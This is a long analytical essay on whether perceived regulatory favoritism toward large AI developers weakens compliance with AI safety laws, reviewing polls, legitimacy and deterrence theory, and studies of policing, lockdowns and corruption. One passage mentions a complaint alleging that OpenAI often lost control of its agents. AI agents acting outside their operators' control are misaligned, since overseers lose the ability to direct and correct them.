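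A pollster or journalist can change a result after the interviews by leaving out the undecided. Corlin (2025), in *New polls shows Europeans want tougher EU enforcement on Big Tech*, reported much higher figures from a European YouGov survey than the group that commissioned it did. Neither explains the difference, but Corlin's figures may have left out people without an opinion, which would produce such a difference. The last column shows how many people had no opinion.

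| Country | "Too relaxed", according to People vs Big Tech | "Too relaxed", according to Corlin | Implied share without an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 42% | 63% | 33% |
| Germany | 47% | 59% | 20% |
| Spain | 38% | 49% | 22% |

France moves from second place to first, apparently because so many French respondents had no opinion. The same calculation would raise Verasight's figure from 43 to 64 percent. A headline writer could then accurately report that nearly two-thirds of Americans *with an opinion* think AI companies propose rules for their own benefit, but many readers would miss the qualification.

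Journalists can also make a survey question more specific when they paraphrase it. TechRound, a British news site, wrote that 84 percent fear the government will put "partnerships with large technology companies" ahead of the public interest. Parker quotes the question as asking about the needs of "the technology sector", which includes small companies. Her version is probably closer to what respondents saw, since she works for the institute and puts the words in quotation marks. If so, the British figure measures suspicion that the government favors the technology industry, but not whether people think it favors large companies over small ones.

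Sponsors can influence results by choosing what to ask. In the Little Tech Association's poll, 68 percent supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies and 3 percent opposed it. TechNet's *Echelon Insights Attitudes Survey Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,020 registered voters for a technology industry association, asked about breaking up American tech companies. Voters opposed this, with 63 percent citing the risk of higher prices. Both results may be accurate, because a voter can want the government to sue Google without wanting it to break up the company. But a reader who saw only one of these polls would get a misleading idea of how tough Americans want the government to be on technology companies.

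### Differences between parties and countries

Distrust of technology companies crosses party lines in the United States. Most Republicans in the University of Southern California survey did not trust big technology companies at all on data centers, although they were slightly less negative than other Americans. Eighty percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans also told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

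The parties differ more over whether to fear companies or the government. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, voters overall now consider Big Tech a greater threat to the country than big government, but Republicans are split, and very conservative voters choose big government by 11 points.

It is much less clear whether belief in favoritism crosses party lines. Verasight breaks down answers to its question about motives only by age. Among adults under 30, 53 percent thought AI companies' proposals were self-serving, compared with 39 percent of those aged 50 and over. The Tech Oversight Project's published results have no breakdown by party, but they allow a rough check. In its sample, 964 people said the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech, and 1,005 had not voted for Trump in 2024, so all 964 could have been people who did not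 vote for him.

A question in the same poll that did not mention Trump drew wider agreement. In response, 1,094 people said tech companies have too much influence in Washington, and they must have included at least 89 Trump voters, possibly far more. Naming a president probably leads some people to answer according to whether they like him, and the question that named Trump might produce the opposite party split if it were asked about a Democratic president.

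Trust in government regulation of AI varies widely between countries. In the Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in March and April 2025, an average of 54 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was 81 percent in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia, but 39 percent in Britain and 32 percent in Japan. Trust in the industry varies too. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes AI as now among the least trusted industries the company tracks, but finds trust stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world.

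These figures do not show where belief in favoritism is most common. A Singaporean could trust her government to regulate AI well and still assume it listens mostly to large companies, perhaps because she thinks those companies know the most about the technology. To compare belief in favoritism across countries, pollsters would have to ask about it directly.

### A question that would measure it

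The best test would describe a violation and change only the size of the company. A pollster could read this to half the respondents:

> *A law requires every AI company to report serious safety failures within three days and sets the same maximum fine for all of them. A company with 20,000 employees reports a failure two weeks late. How likely is it that the government will fine the company?*

The other half would hear about a company with 20 employees. Everyone could answer "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely", "not at all likely" or "don't know". If 60 percent expected a fine for the small company and 40 percent for the large one, the 20-point gap would measure how much more lenient people expect regulators to be with large developers. A gap in the other direction would mean people expect regulators to be harsher on large companies, as OpenAI says California has been.

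No respondent would hear about both companies, so the question would not hint that the pollster is interested in favoritism. Verasight used the same method to test whether a politician's name affects support for a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was 64 percent among people who heard that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it and 69 percent among those who heard only that "a Senator" had. The five-point gap is slightly smaller than the margin of error for comparing two groups of about 850 people, so it may be due to chance. A survey of the same size could reliably detect favoritism only if responses about the large and small companies differed by about six points or more.

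The pollster should also ask people why they do or don't expect a fine. Some may think regulators are afraid of a large company or friendly with its executives, while others may assume it has better lawyers. To test the effect of connections, the pollster could keep the company's size the same and tell only half the respondents that its chief executive had donated to the governor's campaign. The pollster would need separate questions about exemptions in the law and influence over its drafting.

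All the polls described here sampled the general public or registered voters, whose answers may help to predict support for AI safety rules. But compliance depends on executives, engineers and lawyers at AI companies, who know far more about how regulators behave and may have quite different expectations.

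## The view that favoritism weakens willingness to obey

Regulators cannot watch every engineer who decides whether to record a failed safety test, so people who hold this view think AI oversight depends on companies and employees who obey the rules when nobody is checking. Favoritism can reduce that obedience by weakening people's sense of duty and by making them fear they will bear burdens that others avoid.

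### From fair process to duty

The best-known version of the argument about duty comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. According to Tyler, people who think an authority decides fairly come to see it as legitimate and so feel they ought to obey it. They then obey even when they expect no punishment for disobeying.

Favoritism interferes at the start of this chain because, according to Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America*, people expect a fair authority to apply its rules consistently. Suppose the head of a rival developer believes that California ignored OpenAI's missing risk tiers but would pursue his company for the same omission. On Tyler's account, he will feel less obliged to follow his own safety framework, even if the penalty he expects for breaking it hasn't changed.

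The last step in this chain, willingness to obey, matters most for AI oversight. Tyler and Mentovich point out that threats work only while an authority keeps watching, as with drivers who put down their phones when a patrol car appears. They also argue that threats can lead people to think of a rule in terms of its fine, and that these people may then stop thinking of it as an obligation. If so, a regulator that had lost its legitimacy could not easily make up for the loss with larger fines, and would also have to inspect far more.

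Tyler found that leniency can reduce respect for an authority. He interviewed people who had appeared in Chicago's traffic court when judges commonly dismissed the cases of anyone who turned up in person. These people paid no fine and got no record, yet they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a decision. A regulator that quietly drops a case might likewise lose the respect of the company it spares, though a large developer's lawyers would probably welcome the outcome.

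### What Tyler measured in Chicago

For the book, Tyler interviewed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984 and a random 804 of them again a year later (Hamilton, 1991, *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of the book). He asked about six everyday offenses: disturbing the neighbors with noise, littering, drunk driving, speeding, shoplifting inexpensive items and parking illegally (Hertogh, 2015, *What Moves Joe Driver?*).

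Tyler measured legitimacy by asking both whether people felt obliged to obey the authorities regardless of what they stood to gain or lose, and how much they supported the authorities and had confidence in them. He also asked about other possible motives for obeying, including personal morality, the opinions of peers and the risk of punishment.

Personal morality had the strongest influence on how far people said they obeyed these laws, followed by legitimacy and then the risk of punishment. Hertogh describes the effect of punishment in the study as not significant, while Tyler, in a later summary, describes it as small.

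Tyler interviewed the same people twice, which helped him study how their experiences with the police and courts changed their views. Arranging for officers to treat some of them badly would have been unethical. But Hamilton warned that his statistical models were "theories, not facts". Other models might fit the same data, and she thought the results from the repeated interviews most needed replication.

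The study is also an imperfect guide to AI companies. Tyler relied on what people said about their own behavior. Hertogh surveyed 1,182 Dutch traffic offenders and largely confirmed Tyler's results for the offenses they admitted to, but he found important differences when he used evidence of what they had actually done. Tyler also studied the effects of experience only in people who had dealt with the police or courts themselves and had something at stake (652 in the first round and 291 in the second), whereas an executive who reads about a regulator's leniency toward OpenAI knows about it only secondhand.

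Obeying the law is also a much greater burden for an AI company than for someone who has to find a trash can instead of littering. Hamilton doubted that fair procedures could keep desperate people loyal, and gave the example of citizens who are short of potatoes and gain little from being free to complain about it. Founders whose startup will run out of money in two months may likewise feel little obligation to meet a reporting deadline, however fair the regulator is.

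### Doing one's share

In *The Contingencies of Consent* (1997), the political scientist Margaret Levi argues that people accept burdensome duties such as taxes and military service when they trust the government and see others doing their share. She also argues that otherwise willing citizens become less willing when they discover that some people are failing to contribute.

*Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, 2019) describes a trustworthy government as one that keeps its promises, follows fair processes, and can and will punish free-riders, who benefit from what others contribute without contributing themselves. Levi calls it "quasi-voluntary compliance" when people meet a legal requirement out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. She uses "contingent consent" only for things people can freely refuse, such as volunteering for the army. AI regulators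 need both, since a company must report certain incidents but an employee can usually choose whether to offer a tip.

An example in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) closely resembles a complaint about favoritism. In the 1970s, Australian workers whose taxes came straight out of their pay protested against a system that let the well-off evade tax easily. The workers could hardly stop paying, which may be why they protested instead. An AI company whose duties are easy to check might react similarly, continuing to publish its safety framework while lobbying to repeal the law that requires it.

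Levi and colleagues argue that people's willingness to obey depends even more on their belief that others will be caught and punished for disobeying than on their fear of being caught themselves. In their analysis of 2005 interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries, those who thought their government was trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. However, the survey measured attitudes, and Levi later acknowledged that it did not measure whether people actually paid their taxes.

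Levi's mechanism differs from Tyler's because it works through the fear of being the only one who complies. Suppose a regulator has too few staff and ignores all late reports, no matter who sends them. Nobody can accuse it of bias, so a company that obeys from duty has no new reason to stop. A company that worries about free-riders does have a reason, because its competitors are saving money. Now suppose the regulator excuses a large developer because of its connections, and a hospital software maker that doesn't compete with that developer hears about it. The software maker has lost no business, but it may still lose respect for the regulator and feel less bound by its rules.

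The remedies differ too. A heavy fine on the favored developer would reassure competitors, but it would do little to restore anyone's sense of duty to obey if officials appeared to have chosen the amount to satisfy an angry press.

Levi's later work combines the two mechanisms by describing how people with different beliefs about their government behave:

| Belief about the government | When the person complies |
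|---|---|
| Trustworthy and legitimate | Without coercion and without assurance that others comply |
| Trustworthy | If she believes the government will make free-riders comply |
| Neither | Only if coerced |

Favoritism could move a company down this table. A developer that thinks highly of the European Union's AI Office may keep its technical documentation in order whatever its rivals do. After hearing that the office excused a large competitor, it may start to wonder whether other developers keep theirs in order. After several such reports, it may update the documents only when it expects an inspection. Levi considers it overwhelmingly difficult to test the table by changing people's beliefs and watching how they respond.

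### How one violation could spread

A fine can frighten companies that are breaking a rule, but it can also reassure companies that are obeying it. A company that has spent money on compliance learns that its competitors cannot gain an advantage by cheating. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, call this the "reassurance function" of penalties. They cite the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who traces the willingness to obey on condition that others do to a widespread "desire not to be suckered".

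Thornton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a remark by Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during World War II. Bowles said 20 percent of the population would comply with any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would go along as long as the 5 percent were caught and punished. These percentages, which he published in 1971, are his guess about the public and do not measure how companies behave.

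They are still useful for working out what could happen among 100 AI companies. Suppose 20 always comply, 5 try to evade the rules, and each of the other 75 has a threshold, meaning the number of unpunished violators it must see before it stops complying too. The regulator forces four of the evaders to comply but visibly lets the fifth off, so 99 companies are complying at the start. If the regulator then punishes nobody else, the result depends on the thresholds, which are invented here:

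| Thresholds of the 75 companies | Unpunished violators at the end | Companies still complying |
|---|---|---|
| One company at each number from 1 to 75 | 76 | 24 |
| The same, but the company at 1 moves to 2 | 1 | 99 |
| One company at each number from 1 to 10, the other 65 at 20 | 11 | 89 |

In the first row, the company with a threshold of 1 sees the unpunished evader and stops complying. There are now two violators, so the company with a threshold of 2 stops as well, and so on through all 75. The only companies still complying are the 20 that always comply and the four that the regulator forced to.

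In the second row, the only change is that one company has a threshold of 2 instead of 1, yet the violation does not spread. A second unpunished evader would start the collapse, because two companies now have a threshold of 2. In the third row, the violation spreads to ten companies and stops, because the next group will not react until it sees 20 violators.

A regulator could therefore survey the industry, find that nearly everyone is willing to comply, and still not know whether one lenient decision will matter. It can also stop the spread after such a decision if it promptly and publicly punishes the first imitator in the first row, because the others then see only one unpunished violator again.

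Real companies would not count every violator equally. A small developer might ignore ten obscure violators but react strongly to one large competitor that saves months by skipping tests. It might also decide that only the large competitor is immune, and keep complying because it expects to be punished itself. In that case, favoritism would cause resentment but little disobedience.

Secrecy matters too. Competitors cannot distinguish a confidential investigation from no investigation, so it gives them no reassurance until the regulator announces a result.

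Disobedience can also weaken the regulator. Levi (2022), in *Trustworthy Government*, describes a "virtuous circle" in which willing compliance helps a government perform better, which earns it more compliance, and she warns that governments can fall into the opposite cycle. If AI companies stopped reporting incidents candidly, regulators would know less and catch fewer violators, and the companies still reporting candidly would have even less reason to continue.

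Thornton and colleagues studied American environmental law more than 25 years after serious enforcement began, when many companies assumed that violations led to penalties. They say their research reveals little about younger programs, where news of penalties may matter more. SB 53 has no such history of enforcement, though some companies may assume from experience with other laws that California will enforce it.

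### Developers, deployers, employees and users

Nobody appears to have tested either mechanism on AI companies, their staff or their users, so applying them to these groups is an inference. The view is most plausible for smaller frontier developers in California. Since they face no fine under SB 53, their reasons for obeying its reporting rules must be duty, reputation or pressure from investors and customers. If they see a much richer competitor ignore its own safety framework, they may lose their sense of duty and wonder why they are paying for the reports.

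A deployer that suspects a violation has a harder choice, because reporting its supplier to the European Commission may damage a relationship it depends on. In Levi's terms, reporting is closer to volunteering than to paying tax, so the deployer has to trust the Commission to act on the report. Deployers that believe the Commission favors the largest providers should therefore be especially reluctant to report them. However, a lack of reports would be weak evidence of this, since those providers may be obeying the rules.

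Some evidence about employees comes from other industries. *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) describes two studies by Tyler and Steven Blader, one of corporate bankers and one of a large and varied sample of American employees. Employees followed workplace rules more when they saw their company's authority as legitimate and its values as close to their own. Together, these two beliefs mattered more than sanctions. This supports the idea that an engineer's sense of duty affects whether she records a failed test when no one would notice the omission.

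Tyler and Blader's research gives much weaker support to the claim that favoritism stops employees from reporting their employer, because it studied obedience to the company. An employee who considers her company fair may also obey its confidentiality policy, so the same sense of duty that makes her careful in her work could keep her quiet about a dangerous model. Her trust in the attorney general is separate from her view of the company, and probably matters more once she already wants to report.

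Users have no duties under the three main laws, but other laws and the developers' own terms forbid them to use AI for certain purposes. Most people would not help build a weapon even if they thought OpenAI was favored, because they believe it is wrong. Favoritism is more likely to weaken obedience to rules with less moral force. Tyler gives the example of illegally copying software, which some Americans do not consider immoral. A rule requiring people to label AI-generated images might be similar, and someone who thinks large developers ignore their own obligations may not bother with the label.

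### What would prove the view wrong

Several findings would count against the view, though some would damage only one of its two mechanisms:

- People who come to believe that a regulator plays favorites obey as much as before, as long as their own risk of punishment stays the same. This would be the most direct evidence against Tyler's account, and experimenters can look for it by varying how fairly an authority treats people.
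- Belief in favoritism reduces obedience only where companies also expect fewer inspections or smaller fines. Duty should matter most for the things nobody checks, such as an honest internal record of a near miss.
- Companies keep complying at the same rate and the same expense after a direct competitor visibly escapes punishment. Levi's account and Bowles's remark both predict that some would stop.
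- Companies that already obey are no more likely to continue where regulators punish violators than where they let them off. Penalties would then be frightening violators without reassuring anyone.
- Companies break the rules first and complain of favoritism only afterward. Their complaints would then be excuses, and a fairer regulator would get no more obedience from them.

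## Evidence on whether unfair treatment makes people break rules

People who think the police and courts are unfair tend to break the law slightly more often, but this does not prove that unfairness causes lawbreaking. Suppose a driver with a dozen speeding tickets says in a survey that traffic officers are biased. He would give the same answers whether he stopped respecting the speed limit because officers treated him badly, had always sped and came to resent the officers who fined him, or learned both his driving and his opinion of the police from a family that distrusted all authority.

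A survey of AI companies would have the same problem if the companies that complained most about favoritism toward OpenAI also filed the most late reports.

### The dispute over causation

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in a 2017 essay that researchers had not plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes people more willing to obey the law. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they reviewed newer studies and reached much the same conclusion. They found encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes and that some forms of community policing improve citizens' views of the police. But they still saw no good evidence for Tyler's full claim that fair treatment increases legitimacy, which in turn increases obedience.

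According to the research digest *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2017), Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from different fields provided enough evidence to go ahead with police reform. Nagin and Telep say that some people, including Tyler, misread their critique as a complaint about missing randomized experiments. Their main objection is that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, influenced by history, community and family, so one or two polite encounters with an officer may do little to change those views.

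The two sides are partly answering different questions. A police chief deciding whether to train officers in courtesy can reasonably act on incomplete evidence, and Nagin and Telep agree that fair treatment is valuable even if it does not reduce crime. But the claim that favoritism makes people disobey is causal and needs causal evidence. In *The limits of procedural justice*, Thacher finds convincing evidence that perceived fairness and legitimacy go together, but little evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer substantially improve cooperation.

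Nagin and Telep's argument is weaker for AI rules than for policing. Hardly anyone has a lifetime of impressions of an AI regulator, so one well-publicized case could change opinions more. Nagin and Telep are also most skeptical that unfair treatment leads to violence and theft, and a deadline for incident reports has much less moral force than the laws against those crimes.

### What 64 studies found

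*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 studies with about 112,000 participants. Most concerned the police, and others concerned courts, prisons or tax offices. The researchers measured compliance either by actual offending, such as recent offenses or arrests, or by people's stated intentions. The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

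| Relationship | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.10 means that differences in perceived fairness account for about 1 percent of the variation in compliance. The correlation between fairness and legitimacy is much stronger, perhaps partly because the two were measured with similar questions. The legitimacy scales included questions about general trust in the police and courts.

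When Walters and Bolger accounted for legitimacy in studies that followed people over time, they found no direct relationship between perceived fairness and compliance. This is consistent with Tyler's view that fairness affects compliance through legitimacy. Multiplying the two steps in Walters and Bolger's statistical model (0.32 for fairness to legitimacy and 0.22 for legitimacy to compliance) gives an indirect effect of about 0.07. Even if both steps are causal, a large improvement in perceived fairness would raise compliance only slightly.

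Seeing an authority as legitimate may also lead people to judge it as fair. Walters earlier studied 1,142 young men with long histories of delinquency. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate at 18 were more likely to judge them fair at 19, but judging them fair at 18 did not predict seeing them as legitimate at 19. These men seem to have judged the police and courts partly by how they already felt about authority. However, serious young offenders are an unusual group, and executives at AI companies may form their opinions differently.

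One of the 64 studies, which covered 359 Australian tax offenders, is a little closer to the regulation of companies. Its correlation between perceived fairness and compliance was 0.11, about the same as the overall average.

The studies in the meta-analysis treat fairness as a general judgment of how the authorities behave, which may draw on people's own experience as well as what they have heard about others. The meta-analysis therefore does not isolate the effect of seeing someone else treated leniently.

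### Two experiments with the police

Experiments can settle which comes first, because when researchers choose at random where officers will act more fairly, people's existing attitudes did not cause the difference. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, did this with 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia. At half, officers gave the usual test, which took less than 20 seconds. At the other half, they followed a longer script, in which they told drivers the stops were random, explained why drunk driving worried them, asked for the drivers' opinions and thanked them.

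Drivers who heard the script were more satisfied with the officers, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported obeying them more, by 0.07. The second effect is tiny. The average driver in the script group reported more obedience than about 53 percent of the other drivers, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

The trial measured compliance by drivers' own reports of whether they did what the officer asked during the stop. Most people surrounded by police will take a breath test even if the officer is curt, so the script could do little to raise compliance. The survey could not show whether anyone drove drunk less often afterward. Eighteen percent of the script group and 15 percent of the others said the stop had changed their views on drinking and driving, but CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a US Justice Department profile of the trial, notes that drivers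 were not asked in which direction. Only 13 percent of the drivers returned the survey.

Telep later helped run a trial that measured crime itself, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022). The researchers chose 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Arizona; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Houston, Texas. They randomly assigned half the streets to officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice and the other half to officers with only a half-day course on patrolling such places. The trial lasted nine months in each city.

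The training changed how officers behaved. Observers who rode along without knowing which officers had received it rated the trained officers 0.39 standard deviations fairer. Trained officers also made over 60 percent fewer arrests, and recorded crime fell by 14 percent on their streets relative to the other officers' streets.

Residents' opinions did not change as Tyler's theory predicted, though this result appears at first to support it. People on the two sets of streets rated the police about equally fair and legitimate, although those on the trained officers' streets were less likely to say that police harassed people or used too much force. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the theory that fair policing works by increasing legitimacy.

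Something else may therefore have reduced crime, or at least recorded crime. These figures include an incident only when an officer writes it up, so officers who make fewer arrests may record fewer crimes. However, crime fell more than average in Cambridge, where officers in both groups made few arrests. Calls from residents reporting crime fell by a relative 9 percent, which could be due to chance. Legitimacy might have risen if residents had met only trained officers, since other officers still accounted for roughly 40 to 50 percent of police time on those streets.

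The Queensland trial tested how people react to their own treatment. The trial on high-crime streets also captured what residents saw happen to their neighbors, but the researchers did not vary whether the police favored some residents over others.

### An adviser who kept his job

The closest large-scale parallel to hearing that a regulator has favored a large AI developer comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to British Prime Minister Boris Johnson, drove his family from London to Durham during the national lockdown, although his wife had a suspected infection. Two newspapers published the story on May 22. Other senior figures had broken lockdown rules, but Cummings was the first who did not promptly apologize and resign, and the government defended him.

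*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020), a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*, analyzed 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales. In England, confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale between May 21 and May 25, according to City A.M.'s *Dominic Cummings’ lockdown trip harmed confidence in Covid-19 response*. It had not recovered by mid-June.

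The evidence that the scandal caused this drop is good. People in Scotland and Wales, who rated their own governments, showed no similar loss of confidence. Confidence in the health service did not fall either, as it might have if people had simply become gloomier about the pandemic. However, the survey could not separate anger at the trip from anger at the government for excusing it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, also said that trust was already lower in England and that the affair may have been a "last straw".

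The evidence on compliance is much thinner. Fancourt and colleagues report that people were already following the guidelines less closely before May 22, and that the gap between England and the other two nations widened over the next three weeks. But the government had announced on May 10 that England would begin to reopen, while Scotland and Wales kept their restrictions. People in England could have relaxed because their government told them the danger was passing.

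*Has there been a "Cummings effect" on lockdown compliance?* (Calcea, 2020) reported that data from Apple phones showed a sharp increase in driving and walking while the Cummings story was in the news. The data record what people did rather than what they told an interviewer, but they don't show whether a trip was a forbidden visit or a permitted walk. By then people in England could exercise outdoors as often as they liked, and Calcea considered a causal link hard to prove.

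Another team surveyed about 1,000 people just before the story broke and 200 more on May 27. The share who said they had broken the rules because they disagreed with them rose from 4.2 to 9 percent, according to The Conversation's *We asked people if they were breaking lockdown rules*. The increase is probably more than chance, but its size is very uncertain because 9 percent of 200 is only 18 people. The researchers also acknowledged that people may just have become more willing to admit breaking the rules.

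The scandal may even have made some people more careful. *Public compliance and COVID-19* (Jackson, Bradford and colleagues, 2020) surveyed about 1,000 people in ten British cities in early June. Those who thought it acceptable to bend the rules reported less social distancing, and they tended to believe that people in power bend the rules too. But people who were angry at Cummings reported more social distancing than others. Perhaps they did not want to be like him, or perhaps those who had sacrificed the most were the angriest. The survey cannot show whether the anger or the distancing came first.

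Both reactions could occur among AI companies. After reading that OpenAI escaped a penalty, one founder may stop taking the rules seriously, while another may follow them more strictly to show customers that their company is different. These reactions could offset each other, so a regulator that measured only average compliance might find no change.

### Corrupt mayors and cheating students

*The power of example* (Ajzenman, 2018) offers better evidence about behavior. In Mexico, a federal agency audits how municipalities spend federal money and publishes the results about two years after the spending. Ajzenman compared the audits with cheating on a compulsory national school test between 2006 and 2013. Software detected the cheating by finding pairs of classmates with suspiciously similar wrong answers.

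After an audit revealed corruption in a municipality, its secondary school students were 10 percent more likely to cheat, so a town where 50 students would otherwise have cheated had about 55. The effect lasted for more than a year. Cheating increased only when the public learned of the corruption, not when officials misused the money, which makes it less likely that corrupt towns simply had more dishonest children. Primary school students, who probably pay less attention to politics, did not change their behavior.

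The study can separate the effect of a bad example from the effect of weaker deterrence because schools never punished cheating on this test. The increase in cheating was larger in municipalities where people had thought the ruling party was honest. Adults interviewed just after an audit's release reported less honest values than similar adults interviewed just before, and were more likely to think people have to cheat to succeed.

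However, the study concerns corrupt mayors rather than favored companies, and students may have copied a dishonest leader without feeling that anyone had received unfair privileges. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer that hears of OpenAI's missing risk tiers and concludes that everyone leaves them out, regardless of what the attorney general does. The American Economic Association, which published the final version of the study, also reports that the effect was statistically significant only in the quarter of cases with the most corruption, so minor violations may do little to encourage others to break rules.

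If the same thing happens among companies, a watchdog group that exposes a violation may put pressure on the violator but also teach other companies that violations are common.

### Unequal punishment in the laboratory

Van Prooijen, Gallucci and Toeset (2008), in *Procedural justice in punishment systems*, tested what happens when an authority openly applies different punishments to people in the same position, which the evidence on Cummings and the Mexican mayors doesn't show. In two experiments, participants played a group game in which they could cooperate or defect. Some faced a system that would punish any defector, others a system that would punish only some group members for defecting, and others no punishment.

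Players cooperated least when punishment was inconsistent, even less than players who faced no punishment. Weaker deterrence cannot explain this, because without punishment everyone could defect safely. Fear of being exploited is not an obvious explanation either, since without punishment nothing stopped players from exploiting each other. According to the researchers, players under the unfair system did less for their group because they felt marginalized in it.

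This experiment most closely resembles favoritism, because players could compare their own exposure to punishment with that of others. It suggests that a regulator that fines only some violators could get less cooperation than one that fines nobody. But players in a game have very little at stake, and people at a startup may never have felt that they belonged to the same group as OpenAI. Loss of belonging seems more likely to affect companies that work together on voluntary safety standards or share information about attacks.

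### Whether punishing the powerful restores trust

Studies of corruption offer little evidence that punishing the powerful restores trust, at least in the short term, even if leniency toward them destroys it.

China's Communist Party began an anti-corruption campaign in 2012 and had investigated about 350,000 officials by October 2017. Wang and Dickson, in *How corruption investigations undermine regime support*, surveyed people before the campaign and two years into it. Support for the central government and the party fell among people exposed to more investigations, relative to those exposed to fewer. The effect appeared only among respondents who had previously thought officials were honest, because those who already thought officials were corrupt learned nothing new.

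Poertner and Zhang, in *The effects of combating corruption on institutional trust and political engagement*, found a similar reaction in two democracies, Argentina and Costa Rica. Courts there sentenced former presidents Carlos Menem and Rafael Ángel Calderón, respectively, for corruption while national surveys were under way. People interviewed after the sentences trusted institutions less than people interviewed before.

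The two studies agree even though they examined very different cases. Wang and Dickson studied the effect of additional investigations of many officials under an authoritarian government, while Poertner and Zhang studied single convictions of very famous people. The Chinese result is also easier to explain, because Wang and Dickson confirmed that respondents had lowered their opinion of officials' honesty.

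Neither result means that governments would be more trusted if they ignored corruption. Wang and Dickson say they cannot tell what support would have been without any campaign. Opinion may also recover. Pan, Shu and Ye write in *Exploring the dynamics of corruption perceptions in sustained anti-corruption campaigns* that evidence increasingly suggests investigations make people perceive more corruption at first but less eventually. Tsai, Trinh and Liu (2021) argue in *What Makes Anticorruption Punishment Popular?* that punishment builds support by showing that a government is capable and morally committed.

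A penalty against an AI company might damage trust less than these cases did. China, Argentina and Costa Rica were punishing their own current or former leaders, so each case was also evidence against the government. If California wins its lawsuit, it will have proven misconduct by OpenAI rather than by officials. The evidence could still embarrass the state, because voters who assumed that officials were watching AI companies closely may be shocked by how often, according to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents. On Wang and Dickson's theory, voters who already believed that officials protect large technology companies would be less surprised, so they would have less trust to lose.

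These studies measured opinions and did not test whether people followed rules more closely after a powerful person was punished. In the experiments by van Prooijen and colleagues, players cooperated more when punishment was consistent than when it was inconsistent. This result gives regulators a reason to be consistent from the start, but it does not show that a regulator with a reputation for favoritism can win back cooperation with one large fine.

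### How far the findings extend to AI companies

The table separates studies of people's own treatment from studies of how they react to the treatment or conduct of others.

| Study | Whose treatment or conduct | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Bolger | Mixed | Offending and intentions | Very weak relationship with fairness |
| Mazerolle and colleagues | Own | Self-reported obedience at a roadblock | Tiny increase with fairer treatment |
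| Weisburd and colleagues | Own and neighbors' | Recorded crime; residents' opinions | Less crime, no change in legitimacy |
| Fancourt and colleagues | Others' | Trust; self-reported compliance | Clear fall in trust, unclear effect on compliance |
| Ajzenman | Others' | Cheating detected by software | 10 percent more cheating |
| van Prooijen and colleagues | Own compared with others' | Cooperation in a game | Less cooperation under unequal punishment |
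| Wang and Dickson | Others' | Support for the government | Lower support after more investigations |
| Poertner and Zhang | Others' | Trust in institutions | Lower trust after convictions |

Favoritism probably makes some people a little less scrupulous, but none of these studies shows that it causes widespread disobedience. Trust in an authority can fall within days while behavior changes little or not at all. So a poll showing that Americans no longer trust AI regulators would be weak evidence that anyone had started breaking AI safety rules.

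Any estimate of the effect on companies is a guess. If Ajzenman's 10 percent increase applied to AI developers, an industry that normally files 20 late reports a year would file 22. A regulator could easily handle two more, unless other companies noticed and began to file late too. The estimate could be too high, because students risked nothing by cheating and a company risks a fine. It could also be too low, because a company may gain far more by skipping a month of safety tests than a student does by copying an answer.

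The findings apply most directly to decisions that individual employees make without anyone checking. An engineer who could leave a near miss out of the log is in much the same position as a student who could cheat on a test without being punished. The findings apply less directly to a decision to withhold a whole safety report, because lawyers and executives will weigh the possible fine against the cost of complying.

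## The view that penalties and profit decide what firms do

On this view, a company obeys a rule when breaking it would cost more than following it, and whether its managers consider the regulator fair has little influence on what they do. Scholars of regulation call a company that reasons this way an "amoral calculator", a phrase that Thornton and colleagues trace to a 1984 essay by Robert Kagan and John Scholz.

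On this view, penalties and profit decide what firms do even when executives are not greedy. Suppose one AI developer spends a month on safety tests that no regulator checks, while its competitor skips them and releases first. If customers go to whoever releases first, the company that ran the tests will lose revenue until it copies its competitor or its investors replace its managers.

### The calculation

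In its simplest form, a company complies when

> *C* < *p* × (*F* + *R*)

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, *F* is the fine, and *R* is the business the company would lose through damage to its reputation. The chance of a penalty combines two others. If a regulator detects half of all violations and punishes two-fifths of those, *p* is 20 percent. The formula leaves out some costs, since a newspaper can damage a company's reputation even if no regulator acts.

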